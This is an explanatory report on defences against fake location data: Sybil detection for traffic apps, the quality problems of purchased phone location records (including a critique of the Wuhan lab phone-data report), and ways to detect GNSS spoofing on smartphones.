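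### Links between devices that have met

Wang and colleagues concluded that a server cannot reliably authenticate a single phone, because an attacker controls everything the phone sends. They proposed looking at groups instead. A simulated car can claim any position, but it cannot pick up a radio signal from the car beside it. Their defence has five steps:

1. When two phones report being close together, the server sends one of them a random string, which the phone broadcasts as the name of a Wi-Fi network.
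2. The second phone sends the string back. Since Wi-Fi has a short range, a correct answer shows that the phones were close. In tests at highway speed, 98% of attempts worked within 80 m and under 10% beyond 140 m.
3. The server records a link between the two phones, and the link gains weight each time they meet. Over months, these links form a graph of who has met whom.
4. A few trusted points anchor the graph, such as hotel Wi-Fi networks with known locations. Phones that connect through them gain a link to them.
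5. The server simulates many short random walks that start from the trusted points and follow the links, preferring heavier ones. A device's trust score is the chance that a walk ends there, divided by the device's number of links. The lowest scores are the most suspicious.

Real drivers meet many other real drivers, so walks spread easily among them. An attacker can link invented cars to each other freely, but those cars connect to the rest of the graph only through phones the attacker carries around. Suppose 10,000 real users have ten links each, and an attacker's phone has 50 links to them. Once a walk has spread out among the real users, its chance of crossing to the attacker's side is about 50 in 100,000 per step, or at most 0.5% over ten steps. If the attacker has 1,000 invented cars with ten links each, that 0.5% is divided over 10,000 links, while the other 99.5% is divided over the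 real users' 100,000 links. An invented car's score is then about a twentieth of a real user's.

The researchers tested the idea on a simulated graph of 10,000 real users and 1,000 invented ones, with ten trusted points. They measured the probability that a randomly chosen invented device ranks below a randomly chosen real one, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. When all the invented devices were attached through one real phone, this probability stayed above 0.983, even after that phone had made 50,000 links with real users. The extra links help the attacker little, probably because a walk that reaches the phone usually steps straight back to one of its many real users.

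To turn the ranking into alarms, the researchers flagged the lowest-ranked 10%, or 1,100 of the 11,000 devices. With a perfect ranking, these would include all 1,000 invented devices and 100 real ones. The false alarm rate (the share of real devices wrongly flagged) would be 1%, and the precision (the share of alarms that are correct) would be 91%. With a ranking no better than chance, the false alarm rate would be 10% and the precision 9%.

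### Where the graph fails

An attacker with enough real phones can defeat the graph. When the 1,000 invented devices were spread over 500 real phones that had met real users, the ranking fell to 0.5. Wang and colleagues consider this too expensive for most attackers, who would have to buy the phones and drive them around. A state may be able to afford it. The graph would also have accepted Weckert's phones, because they were real and could have exchanged strings with passing drivers. It proves that devices were near each other, but not how many people or cars they represent.

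Small groups are harder to find than the headline results suggest, and 20 invented cars are more than enough to create a false jam on a quiet road. For 20 invented devices attached through one phone, the ranking result was 0.90, which the researchers count as a success. At that score, the average invented device ranks below 90% of the 10,000 real users, so an administrator working up from the bottom of the list would pass about 1,000 real users before reaching it.

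Honest drivers also have the fewest chances to form links on quiet roads. A farmer who seldom passes another user of the app may look much like an invented car, and so may anyone who has just installed it. The researchers suggest giving newcomers less weight in traffic estimates until they have completed a trip and gained some links. On a road used only by such people, the map would then have little reliable data, and a single slow vehicle was enough to distort it on empty roads. The simulation probably understates this problem. It drew meetings from a statistical model, because no public data on real movements was large enough, and it started only when 99.9% of users had links.

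Another approach is to look for vehicles whose paths are suspiciously similar. Khan, Utsho and Jahan (2026) report in *A Robust Framework for Sybil Attack Detection in Vehicular Ad Hoc Networks* that they detected 99% of attacks in sparse areas this way. Their method is for networks in which cars exchange messages with roadside radio units. An ordinary phone app has no such units. They also note that honest cars on the same road follow similar paths, which caused many false alarms in earlier systems.

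### Attestation, identity checks and rate limits

Device attestation uses a key locked inside a phone's hardware to sign a statement about the phone and the app. The server sends a fresh challenge, the phone signs its answer, and the server checks the signature against certificates from the manufacturer or platform. A program that imitates the app has no such key. Apple offers this as App Attest and Google as the Play Integrity API. According to *Extending Layered Attestation into ARM Application Run-Times* (2026), these services measure the app when it loads but not while it runs.

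Google's service gives three main verdicts, which it tightened in May 2025. Google's *Improved verdicts in Android 13 and later devices* explains them:

- Basic: the check took place on a physical Android device, but Google cannot guarantee that this device is not passing on requests from a simulated one.
- Device: the phone is genuine and runs certified, unmodified system software.
- Strong: the phone has also had a security update within the past year.

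Google estimated that the new rules would reduce device verdicts by about 0.4% and strong verdicts by about 14.5%. A service that requires the strong verdict therefore excludes many honest people with older phones. In 2024, Niantic Spatial's support pages for the location game Ingress announced that players would need the strong verdict from June. In February 2025, Ingress' *Updating our Google Play Integrity API settings* announced a check for basic integrity instead. Android Authority points out that phones whose owners have modified the system software can pass the basic check.

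Attestation can intrude less on privacy than the methods it replaces. Google expected the hardware-based verdicts to cut the device data that its servers collect and evaluate by about 90% (Android Developers Blog, 2024). But attestation identifies a phone without verifying its location. An attested report can still carry a false position, as a signed AIS message can, and all 99 phones in the handcart would pass. A service also has to limit how many accounts each phone can open, or someone could use one genuine phone to open hundreds.

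Few apps have used the underlying Android mechanism directly. *KeyDroid* (2025) found that apps requested attestation for 0.98% of the keys they created. It also cites a January 2021 scan in which only five of 112,886 apps used attestation. These counts probably leave out apps that rely on Google's ready-made service.

Phone number verification is a more common check but a much weaker one. Researchers at the University of Cambridge spent a year tracking the prices of services that receive verification codes for customers. The Star's *Key barrier to online fraud can be bypassed for pennies, say researchers* (2025) puts the typical price below 30 US cents, and Min (2025), in *Cheap online fake accounts make misinformation a ‘thriving underground market’, study finds*, reports prices from 8 cents. At those rates, 1,000 verified accounts cost $80 to $300. Prices are high in Japan and Australia,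 where SIM cards cost more and buyers must show photo identification. Stricter identity checks therefore raise the attacker's costs, but they also tie an honest driver's movements to a legal name.

Rate limits apply to each account separately, so an operator can get around them by opening more accounts. The speed-detector app in the 2021 study blocked users who added too many points, and accepted only 15% to 27% of the researchers' first attempts. When the researchers slowed down and spread the work over 86 fake users, the app accepted nearly every point. Limits on reports also don't stop a fake car that makes no reports and distorts the map through its speed alone.

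| Defence | What 1,000 false devices would require | Cost to honest contributors |
|---|---|---|
| Co-location graph | Hundreds of real phones that meet real users | The server learns who met whom, and new or rural users look suspicious |
| Device attestation | Genuine phones, or a way to share a few of them | Owners of old or modified phones may lose access |
| Phone number check | $80 to $300 | Reports become traceable to a phone number |
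| Photo identification | Borrowed, bought or forged identities | Reports become traceable to a person, and some people will leave |
| Rate limit | More accounts and more patience | The most active reporters may get blocked |

Services can also ask a phone for evidence of its surroundings. Handaja and Lagesse trained a model to compare reported temperature, humidity and air pressure with normal values for the place and time. It detected arbitrary values well, but did little better than chance on realistic ones. Anyone can look up the weather, so such evidence mainly stops careless attackers.

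### What large platforms do now

In 2025 and 2026, the large platforms mostly combined simple checks on accounts with automated screening of their submissions. Waze asks people who open an account to verify an email address, and its *Terms of Use* forbid fake accounts and reports. Waze's *Report traffic* advises users to send no more than one report a minute. Waze blocks an account for 24 hours the first time it is flagged for excessive reporting, seven days the second time and 30 days the third. Drivers can still make a wrong report expire sooner by marking it "not there". The guidance does not mention anything like the co-location graph that Wang and colleagues recommended to Waze.

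Waze also holds back some reports until a trusted driver has confirmed them, according to Android Authority's *Waze's police alerts are MIA for some* (2026). This makes fake accounts less useful, because a new account has no record of accurate reports. But it can also delay or lose a true report when no trusted driver passes by. In August 2026, users, including one who had used Waze for six years, complained that their police reports never appeared on the map. A faulty app update may have been the cause, but drivers cannot tell whether a report is missing because of a fault or because it is awaiting confirmation.

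Google Maps screens contributions with trained models. According to an older Google post, *A look at how we tackle fake and fraudulent contributed content*, the models compare contributors with ordinary users, who look up directions and tend to review places near one another. This excludes nobody in advance, but Google must know how ordinary users move around.

*New ways we're protecting businesses on Maps* (Samantaray, 2026) reports that in 2025 Google blocked or removed over 292 million reviews and published more than 1 billion, so it rejected roughly one in five. It also blocked 79 million edits, removed over 13 million fake business profiles and restricted more than 782,000 accounts. These totals show the scale of the problem but not how well the screening works, because Google cannot count the fakes it missed. Some of the rejected reviews came from real people who broke the rules. The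 figures also exclude traffic data, so they don't show how many fake cars it would now take to make a road appear congested on the map.

Google can defend its traffic data against false reports without identifying phones. Engadget's *How Google Maps uses AI to forecast traffic* describes how the company compares live phone reports with historical patterns and also uses data from road agencies' sensors and commercial suppliers. False reports from a thousand invented phones would conflict with the readings from a road sensor and the usual speed for that hour. Many minor roads have no sensor and too little traffic for a reliable history, so the map still depends mainly on phones there.

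## Purchased phone location data: unknown origin and thin coverage

A navigation company can test the phones it counts because it exchanges messages with them, but a buyer of commercial phone location data receives only a finished file and cannot run such tests. Some of the records may be false. The genuine ones usually cover only a small part of a person's movements, so an analyst can draw a false conclusion even if every record is true.

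### From the phone to the buyer

A location record begins when somebody lets an app use the phone's location. Android then gives the same access to every software development kit inside that app, because it has no separate permission for kits. *Developers Beware Ad Libraries Betray Your Users Location Privacy* (2026), an investigation by the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, identifies four advertising kits that collect location by default once the app has permission. They come from InMobi, BidMachine, Verve and Huawei. A developer who never opens the settings may supply location data without knowing it.

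Some brokers pay developers to include a kit that sends positions straight to the broker. Others collect them through real-time bidding, the automatic auction that decides which advertisement a person sees. EFF's *Targeted Advertising Gives Your Location Government Just Ask CBP* (2026) describes how it works:

1. The app asks an advertising company to fill a space on the screen.
2. The company puts what it knows about the user into a bid request, which may include the advertising identifier, GPS coordinates and the name of the app, and sends it to thousands of potential advertisers.
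3. The advertisers use this information to decide whether to bid.
4. The highest bidder shows its advertisement, but all the others have received the data too and can keep it.

A broker can therefore gather locations by joining auctions, without any contact with the app. When hackers breached the broker Gravy Analytics in 2025, the stolen data pointed to thousands of apps as possible sources. Many of the apps' developers told journalists they had no relationship with Gravy.

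The US Federal Trade Commission's (FTC) *Mobilewalla Complaint* alleges that the data broker Mobilewalla bid for advertising space on behalf of clients and kept the data from the bid requests even when it lost the auction, which the exchanges' terms forbade. Mobilewalla estimated that about 60% of its consumer data between January 2018 and June 2020 came from auctions. It bought the rest from other brokers and aggregators, which might themselves have bought it. Mobilewalla then sold raw location data to advertisers, analytics firms and other brokers. According to the FTC, Gravy Analytics also collected nothing directly from consumers and bought from suppliers that included other aggregators.

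Mobilewalla knew little about the apps at the start of these chains. Some of its suppliers got data from thousands of apps, but Mobilewalla typically examined only three to five of those apps, once, before signing a contract. It checked only whether the apps told users about the data collection, which would not have shown whether the locations were accurate.

### Where the records go wrong

Errors can enter before a record leaves the phone. Verve told EFF that its Android software kit reads a stored position derived from networks, not GPS, and makes it coarser. EFF confirmed from the kit's public code that it rounds both coordinates to two decimal places. One hundredth of a degree of latitude is 1.1 km, so rounding alone can shift a phone's recorded position by up to 560 m north or south. It also gives all phones in the same grid cell identical coordinates, which a careless analyst might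 mistake for a crowd.

A stored position may also be out of date. If the record carries the time of the advertising request, a passenger travelling at 100 km/h whose stored position is six minutes old appears 10 km behind the car. A buyer could allow for rounding by raising the stated error, but would need to know which kit produced the record and how it handled locations. The kit's documentation may be wrong. BidMachine stated in its documentation that it collected only coarse locations, and corrected the page after EFF observed two apps sending precise coordinates to one of its domains.

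The number of decimal places in a coordinate is a poor guide to its quality, because someone who invents a position can supply as many as the buyer wants. Gravy Analytics asked for at least five in its documentation, according to the FTC. The fifth decimal place of latitude corresponds to about 1.1 m, which is finer than a phone's usual accuracy.

Apps have a financial reason to invent positions. Advertisers pay significantly more for requests that include a location, and MarTech's *Gravy's 'location data forensics' seeks to identify, minimize fraud in programmatic bidstreams* notes that a publisher or app may pass on a questionable or fake one just to satisfy the request. Intermediaries between the app and the advertiser can also alter a genuine position. Puentes, in *As Data Sales Rise, Questionable Provenance Proves A Growing Threat*, proposes that bidders attach the coordinates they relied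 on to the advertisement, so that somebody can compare them with those in the original request. Puentes ran an advertising security company and was promoting the kind of check that such companies sell. The comparison would expose an intermediary that changed the coordinates, but it would miss an app that invented them, because the two sets would match.

Resale creates duplicates. Thousands of companies can receive the same bid request, and a broker may record its location data at the auction and then buy the same data from two other companies. If a system treats the three copies as independent measurements with an error of 20 m each, inverse-variance weighting gives a combined error of 20/√3, or 11.5 m, although the extra copies add no information. Identical copies are easy to remove, but they become harder to recognise once one broker has rounded the coordinates and another has replaced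 the observation time with the delivery time.

Sellers can also put new dates on old records. The location data company AirSage (2025) describes testing a prospective supplier's data against events with a known time and place. The data showed normal traffic on highways and bridges that accidents or repairs had closed completely. At Busch Stadium in St. Louis, it lacked clear peaks on game days and showed visitors on days without a game. At Sami Ofer Stadium in Haifa, it showed no sign of an event on 2 November 2022 that drew over 30,000 people, but showed surges when there was no event. AirSage suspected that the supplier had manipulated timestamps or recycled old data.

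Recycled data would be hard to catch in other ways. It records real people who follow roads at plausible speeds and return home at night, and only the date is false. A road closure works as a test because the seller would have to know about it to imitate its effects. AirSage has an interest in the result, since it sells data on the promise that it has screened its suppliers. It does not name the supplier that failed, and it presents a few chosen examples from what it says were hundreds of comparisons. The examples show what a bad data set can look like, but they can't be used to estimate how common such data sets are.

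### Vendors' figures for fraud

Most figures for how much location data is false come from companies that sell filtering or filtered data. The best known is that up to 80% of location data in advertising auctions is "fraudulent or suspicious". MarTech attributes it to Gravy Analytics, which was then launching a service to remove such data. Puentes repeats the number, attributing it to "some reports", but omits "suspicious".

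Gravy Analytics' *Debunking Myths in Location Data* lists the claim of 80% or more as a myth and reports that about 30% of bids in one source were suspect. The company's *How location data analysts spot fraudulent signals and improve accuracy* gives a figure of up to 60% in a passage about fraudulent or low-accuracy data. In AdExchanger's *Location Inaccuracy Is A Bigger Problem Than Fraud*, a manager at the advertising firm Dstillery said the firm threw out 50% to 70% of the GPS coordinates it saw every day because they were questionable.

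These numbers measure different things. A genuine position that a phone derived from a cell mast may be discarded because it is too coarse for an advertiser. A figure preceded by "up to" is the worst case and doesn't show how often that case occurs. Gravy Analytics also found large differences between apps, so even an accurate average for all auctions would be a poor guide to one purchased file. A buyer can reasonably conclude that firms in the trade discard a large share of what they receive, but none of the percentages can be used as the probability that a given record is false.

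### How much of a day the records cover

Even after a buyer removes every false record, purchased location data leaves most of each person's day blank. US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) bought such data in a pilot between 2019 and 2021. In a document obtained by the news site 404 Media, CBP explained that auction data "is recorded when an advertisement is served". A phone in a pocket, showing no advertisements, produces no such record. Gaps also occur because users switch location off and operating systems limit what apps do in the background.

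*Location-Based Service (LBS) Data Quality Metrics and Effects on Mobility Inference* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) measures gaps in phone location data that the company Spectus supplied for the Boston area for January and February 2020. It tests each user's data one day at a time. The strictest test required at least 300 records in a day, spread over at least 40 of the 48 half-hours, with no gap longer than 40 minutes. Of about 25 million user-days, 283,083 (1.1%) passed. The most lenient test required 20 records in ten different half-hours and allowed a gap of eight hours, but about 69% of user-days still failed.

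The gaps were not spread evenly over the population. The contrast was sharpest when the researchers sorted neighbourhoods by education:

| Neighbourhoods | Residents with a degree | Residents in the data | Days passing the strictest test | Days passing the most lenient test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least educated fifth | 10% | 7.0% | 1.46% | 35% |
| Most educated fifth | 61% | 11.1% | 0.48% | 19% |

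The more educated areas contributed more people but worse records. If users in both groups appear on the same number of days, the least educated fifth supplies about twice as many well-recorded days per resident (7.0 × 1.46 against 11.1 × 0.48). Scaling each group up to its true population corrects the number of people but not the quality of their records. Wu and colleagues suggest that better-educated and richer people guard their privacy more, though they did not test this. The pattern for income also depends on the test, since the richest fifth of neighbourhoods had the lowest share of days passing the strictest test but the highest share passing the intermediate one.

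To find out how gaps distort results, the researchers needed to know where people had really been. They did not, so they took the most complete records they could find, 24-hour records from 132 users with data in every half-hour, and treated these as the truth. They then deleted parts of each record and ran the same software on the full and thinned versions to count the places where the person had stopped. A regression on the results gave this formula:

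error in number of stops = −7.53 + 0.0021 × records + 0.122 × half-hours covered

For a day with 100 records in 20 half-hours, the sum is −7.53 + 0.21 + 2.44, or about −4.9, so the software would miss nearly five stops. It would still miss two on a day that barely passes the strictest test, with 300 records in 40 half-hours. Spreading records over more of the day helps far more than adding records. Covering ten more half-hours recovers 1.2 stops, while 100 more records in the same half-hours recover 0.2.

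The formula accounts for 54% of the variation in the error, so it gives only a rough estimate for any one day. It also reflects a software setting that ruled out any stop spanning a gap of more than 30 minutes in the data. A longer limit would find more stops, but only by assuming that a phone stayed where it was while it sent no data. The full records came from the same vendor as the rest, so the method measures the effect of gaps but would not reveal recycled or invented data.

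### Simulated people

Another way to obtain ground truth is to make it. Li and Barreras (2024), in *Garden city*, built a simulator whose output looks like purchased phone data but whose true movements are known exactly. It works in four stages:

1. It lays out a small city of homes, workplaces, shops and parks on a grid of 15 m blocks.
2. It gives each simulated person a diary. At each step the person stays put, returns to a familiar place or explores a new one. Places visited often are more likely to attract a return visit, and the chance of exploring a particular new building falls with the square of its distance. Rules for the time of day keep people from going to work at midnight.
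3. It turns the diary into a complete track, including small random movements inside each building.
4. It keeps only scattered moments from the track and adds a random error to each position. Every record makes another one soon afterwards more likely, which produces the bursts and long silences that are typical of commercial data.

A researcher can then run a stop-finding program on the thinned track and compare the stops it finds with the diary. This can show at what density of records the program starts to miss lunch breaks, or whether noise near a wall makes it split one visit into two. Li and Barreras offer the method as an intermediate form of validation. Testing in the simulated city can reveal faults in a program, but a program that passes may still fail on purchased data, because the simulator places gaps in the records at random, whereas the gaps in a real phone's records may depend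 on where its owner is.

*Use of Mobile Device Location Data for Visitor Monitoring in Backcountry Areas* compares purchased phone data with a random sample of tracks from handheld GPS units in the Rattlesnake National Recreation Area. The phone data under-represented people who went into the backcountry, where mobile coverage is often poor. A manager who relied on it would underestimate use of the remote trails. The comparison covers only one area, and the shortfall may be larger or smaller elsewhere.

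Coverage also changes over time for reasons unrelated to movement. Since 2021, Apple has made apps ask users before using the advertising identifier, and 96% of US users refused, according to EFF. A data set built on that identifier would have lost most American iPhones even if their owners moved around as much as before. The FTC reports Mobilewalla's estimates of how many identifiers it had collected with a location: 77 million in 2018, 273 million in 2019, 183 million in 2021, and 10 million in the first four months of 2022, before news outlets exposed its practices. A chart of such raw counts would appear to show the number of people rising sharply and then collapsing. The FTC has since barred the company from collecting auction data for any purpose other than taking part in the auctions.

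### The report on the Wuhan laboratory

In May 2020, a document that circulated in the US Congress treated a lack of phone activity as evidence of an emergency at the Wuhan Institute of Virology. Analysts at the Multi-Agency Collaboration Environment (MACE), part of the defence contractor Sierra Nevada, had examined commercial phone locations around the institute, along with satellite images and social media posts. *Report says cellphone data suggests October shutdown at Wuhan lab* (Dilanian, Arrow and colleagues, 2020), an NBC News story, described their main claims. The analysts had found no phone activity in a high-security part of the institute from 7 to 24 October 2019. They inferred that a "hazardous event" might have occurred between 6 and 11 October, and said their findings supported the claim that the COVID-19 virus was released from the institute. The Department of Defense said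 that MACE had not produced the report in coordination with it.

The analysis rested on at most seven phones, according to The Daily Beast's *Busted*. Jeffrey Lewis of the Center for Nonproliferation Studies, who reviewed it for the outlet, counted two or fewer in most months. A Dutch virologist who had visited a nearby site of the institute told NBC that 200 to 300 people worked there. If the high-security site had a similar number of staff, seven phones would represent about 3% of them and two phones 1% or less. One or two people going on leave, changing jobs or deleting an app could therefore have caused the whole gap in phone activity.

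Lewis also pointed out that the data contained no devices at all in March and April 2019, though nobody had proposed an accident that spring. Mendel's post on the forum Metabunk, *The E-PAI report on the Origins of COVID-19*, similarly found from the report's own charts that March and April were quieter than October. Ruaridh Arrow, who led NBC's verification team in London, gave a conflicting account. He wrote that the count had never exceeded ten before the alleged shutdown, but had not fallen to zero in the previous 18 months either, according to Arab News' *US, UK intelligence agencies investigating Wuhan lab virus link* (2020). The two statements may refer to different parts of the site or to different charts. Even if Arrow is right about monthly counts, they could hide earlier silences of 18 days. October's own count was not zero, because the silence began after the 6th and ended on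 the 24th.

The analysts had also overlooked that the first week of October is one of China's "golden weeks", a public holiday when many people travel. This explains less than the other objections, because the gap began as that week was ending and continued for more than two weeks afterwards. The holiday could account for the start of the gap, and for more of it if staff took extra leave.

The report's claim that there was "absolutely no traffic" near the institute from 14 to 19 October was easier to test. The report said the authorities had probably set up roadblocks. An Airbus satellite image from 15 October showed vehicles on the road north of the institute. A Maxar image from 17 October showed them on the road, in the laboratory's car park and at neighbouring buildings, in a pattern that Lewis judged identical to other days. The Maxar images also showed an almost finished highway close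 by, which would explain any road closures.

The comparison itself may explain part of the missing traffic. According to Mendel, the analysts compared a map of nine months of phone records with a map of six days, Monday to Saturday. Even if traffic were constant, nine months would contain about 45 times as many records as six days, so the second map would look almost empty in any week. The analysts also showed no figures for the rest of Wuhan, so readers cannot tell whether phones disappeared from one road or from the supplier's data for the whole city.

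The report also wrongly stated that the institute had cancelled a conference on laboratory safety planned for early November. Through a simple search, Nick Waters of the investigative group Bellingcat found a Facebook post by a Pakistani scientist who had attended, with selfies taken there. Dilanian and colleagues also established that the conference took place, and saw a second version of the report with a note saying so.

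US intelligence agencies had already received similar reports based on phone and satellite data. They checked them against overhead images and their own data, could not confirm a shutdown, and called the reports "inconclusive". The images from 15 and 17 October show that the road was not empty and the site was not deserted on those days. Neither the images nor the phone records can show what happened inside the building. The case therefore helps in judging the quality of this evidence but not in determining the origin of the pandemic.

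### How often silence occurs by chance

The analysts could have calculated how surprising an 18-day silence was. Suppose sightings of a site occur independently and at a constant average rate of one every six days. The expected number in 18 days is then three. The probability of seeing none when the expected number is *m* is e^−*m*, so the probability of an 18-day silence is e^−3, or about 5%.

A site where nothing unusual ever happens would still have about three silences of 18 days or more each year. Sightings that average one every six days leave about 61 intervals in a year, and about 5% of those will last at least 18 days by chance. Counting only the 20 or so separate 18-day blocks in a year, each with a 5% chance of being silent, would give about one silence. That count misses silences that run from one block into the next, which an analyst scanning the calendar would notice.

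The result depends heavily on the rate of sightings:

| Average time between sightings | Chance that a given 18 days are silent | Expected silences of 18 days or more per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | about 1 in 66 million | practically none |
| 3 days | 0.25% | 0.3 |
| 6 days | 5% | 3 |
| 10 days | 17% | 6 |

At a site with daily sightings, 18 days without one would be strong evidence that something had changed, although the change might be in the data supply. A gap that long is routine at a site where only one or two phones appear now and then.

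It also matters when the analyst chose the dates. If a shutdown would certainly silence the phones, and the analyst chose 7 to 24 October before seeing the data, silence would be 20 times as likely with a shutdown as without one (100% against 5%). If the analyst looks for any silence of that length within three months, chance produces one 54% of the time, and the ratio falls below two. Over a full year, chance produces one 97% of the time, so finding one is almost no evidence of a shutdown. Senator Marco Rubio suggested at the time that a dramatic drop in activity compared with the previous 18 months would strongly indicate an incident. At one sighting every six days, those 18 months would contain four or five silences as long as the one in October.

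The calculation understates the chance of a long gap because it assumes that sightings are independent, whereas commercial records come in bursts. If the same 61 sightings a year arrive in groups of three, there are only about 20 groups, one every 18 days on average, and the chance of no sightings in a given 18 days rises from 5% to 37%. Data from several phones does not necessarily reduce that chance. If all sightings were independent, two phones each seen every six days on average would both go unseen for a given 18 days only 0.25% of the time. But if both records come through the same app, one update that removes the advertising kit stops both at once, and the chance is back near that for a single phone.

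When phones disappear from a site in the data, an analyst can check whether the data supply is the cause if the broker names the app behind each record, as some of Mobilewalla's suppliers did. If the same app's phones also disappeared from offices across the city, the data supply is probably the cause. If they disappeared only from that site, the change is worth investigating, provided that enough phones used to appear there.

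## Testing one device's signal against physics and its other sensors

Someone who buys a location file has little to check besides coordinates and times. The phone that produced them had a satellite receiver, motion sensors, a clock, and radios for Wi-Fi and mobile networks. If an attacker falsifies only the satellite signal, software on the phone can compare it with the other readings and look for contradictions.

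### The basic test

The simplest test divides the gap between two sources by the gap that their ordinary errors would produce. If the sources have independent errors σ₁ and σ₂, the score is

*z* = gap / √(σ₁² + σ₂²)

The phone on a straight street had a satellite position (error 5 m) and a Wi-Fi position (error 20 m) that were 100 m apart. The expected gap is 20.6 m, so *z* is about 4.9. Genuine readings with bell-curve errors produce a *z* above 3 only about once in 370 checks.

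The system raises an alarm when *z* exceeds a threshold. A lower threshold detects smaller attacks but causes more false alarms. The table assumes that the phone runs the test once a second and that an attacker shifts the phone's satellite-derived position by 50 m or 100 m.

| Threshold for *z* | False alarm rate | False alarms per day | 50 m shifts detected | 100 m shifts detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
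| 2 | 4.6% | 3,900 | 66% | 99.8% |
| 3 | 0.27% | 233 | 28% | 97% |
| 4 | 0.006% | 5 | 6% | 80% |
| 5 | 0.00006% | 1 in 20 days | 0.5% | 44% |

The last two columns give the chance of detection in a single check. Repeating the check helps less than it would if the errors were independent, because a Wi-Fi position that is 20 m off now will probably be off by a similar amount a second later. For the same reason, false alarms tend to come in runs.

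No threshold in the table works well for the 50 m shift, because the Wi-Fi position is too imprecise. A second source with an error of 5 m would reduce the expected gap to 7.1 m and raise the score for a 50 m shift from 2.4 to 7.1.

Like inverse-variance weighting, the test also depends on the stated errors being accurate. Suppose the phone is among tall buildings, where its satellite error is 50 m, but the software still assumes 5 m. With a threshold of 3, the test raises an alarm whenever the gap between the readings exceeds 62 m. Genuine readings will differ by that much in 25% of checks, instead of 0.27%.

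Even a very high score shows only that the two sources disagree. Identifying which is false requires a third source or evidence from the satellite signal itself.

### What phones expose to software

Many published tests need a better receiver than a phone has. *GNSS Spoofing in Mobile Devices* (Argo, Nardin and colleagues, 2026) surveys the tests that could run on ordinary smartphones, mainly Android ones. Since 2016, Android has let apps read some of the receiver's raw measurements: its amplifier setting, the strength of each satellite's signal relative to the noise, and each satellite's distance and how fast that distance is changing. No phone on the market gives apps the digitised radio signal or the details of how the receiver matched it to each satellite's code. Phones also lack the antenna arrays that let specialised receivers reject signals from the wrong direction.

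Argo and colleagues distinguish three levels of defence: detecting that some signals are false, identifying which ones, and restoring a position the user can trust. Most of the phone methods they reviewed reach only the first level, and none reaches the third. An app that detects spoofing can warn its user, but it generally cannot make the receiver drop the false signals, so other apps may still receive the false position. They therefore recommend that chip manufacturers build in the defences. Android had no built-in spoofing defence when the survey appeared in October 2026.

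Phones have some accidental resistance to counterfeit signals. In one experiment the survey describes, three Android phones tracked such signals but often left them out of the position calculation. The researchers credited genuine signals on a second frequency, along with Wi-Fi and mobile networks. When the same team tested 18 phones under harder conditions, many more reported the false position, so a phone that withstands one attack may fail against another.

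### Tests on the satellite signal

The most common phone test checks received power. Satellite signals arrive weaker than the background noise, and a counterfeit usually has to be stronger than the real signals to displace them. The receiver turns down its amplifier to compensate for the extra power. If the affected satellites' signals also become clearer, spoofing is likely. If they become weaker, the cause is probably jamming, since the extra power is only noise. An obstruction such as a roof weakens the signals without adding power.

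The test is hard to standardise because phone models report the amplifier setting differently. The reported number rises with amplification on some models and falls on others. Some models report an absolute value and others a relative one, so a threshold that suits one phone can be meaningless on another. Google's GNSSLogger app includes an experimental version of the test, but Google has not made it part of Android.

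According to *GNSS Spoofing Detection Method Based on the Pseudorange Difference Between Epochs*, the most widely deployed detectors look for changes in power or distortions in the signal, and they work well against unsophisticated attacks. However, a careful attacker can match the power of the real signals. According to Help Net Security's *Researchers develop tool to expose GPS signal spoofing in transit networks* (2026), Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States has built a portable detector for trucks that can tell fake signals from real ones even when their power matches, and can do so while the truck is moving. The detector is a separate device rather than software for an existing phone.

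Another test compares how the signals' strengths vary over a few seconds. Real signals come from satellites in different parts of the sky, so a passing bus or a turn of the phone affects each one differently. Counterfeits from a single antenna all take the same path to the phone, so they tend to strengthen and fade together. Software can calculate the correlation between every pair of signals and flag those that vary together. This test reaches the second level, identifying the suspect signals, and depends less on the phone model because it uses only relative changes. An attacker with several antennas in different places could weaken the correlation.

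Some phones receive satellite signals on two frequencies, L1 and L5. Argo and colleagues report that many of these phones accepted false positions from counterfeit L1 signals, including during a real spoofing event in Haifa. When an attacker counterfeits only L1, the L5 measurements should expose the attack and could even supply the true position. They think this often fails because many chips use L1 to find the L5 signal, so an error in L1 carries over to L5. Their own chip, which searches for L5 independently, kept the correct position. Searching independently would not help against an attacker who counterfeits both frequencies.

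A receiver can also check for spoofing by comparing two measurements of how its distance from a satellite changes. It calculates the distance from the arrival time of the code, a known sequence of pulses. It measures the change in distance separately by counting waves of the carrier, the radio wave that transmits the code. On GPS's main civilian frequency, each wave is about 19 cm long, so if the code shows that a satellite has come 190 m closer in a second, the receiver should have counted about 1,000 waves. If a spoofer shifts the code's timing so that the measured distance changes by an extra 5 m per second, but doesn't adjust the carrier, the two measurements will differ by 50 m after ten seconds. That is far more than the atmosphere would normally cause in that time. A spoofer who shifts both together would pass this test.

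### Motion sensors

Radio interference does not affect a phone's accelerometer or gyroscope, which measure acceleration and rotation. If satellite positioning shows the phone turning a corner but the gyroscope records no turn, one of them is wrong. *Spoofing Detection Using GNSS/INS/Odometer Coupling for Vehicular Navigation* (Broumandan and Lachapelle, 2018) proposed such a check for cars that also uses the odometer.

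Motion sensors are reliable only over short periods, because small errors accumulate. If an accelerometer reads 0.1 m/s² too high, the error in the position calculated from it grows with the square of time, reaching 0.2 m after two seconds and 180 m after a minute. *Consumer INS Coupled with Carrier Phase Measurements for GNSS Spoofing Detection* (2025) therefore compares motion with the satellite signal's carrier phase over very short intervals. At Jammertest 2024, an annual event in Norway where the authorities permit real jamming and spoofing, this method was at best 90% accurate in telling whether spoofing was present. One wrong answer in ten would still be too many for a test that runs continuously. Sensors of the type used in phones performed as well as expensive industrial ones.

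False alarms are the main difficulty. The most complete phone version of this test in Argo and colleagues' survey predicts the next satellite position from the motion sensors and measures the gap between the predicted and reported positions. It reliably detected strong spoofing on three phones. But the gap also grew where signals were weak or reflected off buildings, and its normal size differed from phone to phone. Another study achieved a low false alarm rate on two phones but did not expose them to spoofing, so it could not measure how many attacks the test would miss.

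### Wi-Fi, cell and clock checks

An Android app called GNSSAlarm, from researchers at the University of Colorado Boulder, combines four checks and rates spoofing as more likely the more of them fail:

- The satellite position is more than 200 m from the Wi-Fi and cell position.
- Satellite time differs from the phone's own clock by more than two seconds.
- The amplifier setting and signal strengths change in the way that spoofing would cause.
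- Android reports that another app is supplying a made-up position, with no radio attack at all.

The clock check is easy to run and would have detected the false signal at a satellite navigation conference in Portland in 2017. Somebody there failed to shut off a signal simulator properly, and many phones within about 10 m displayed the wrong date or time. An attacker can avoid the check by broadcasting the correct time.

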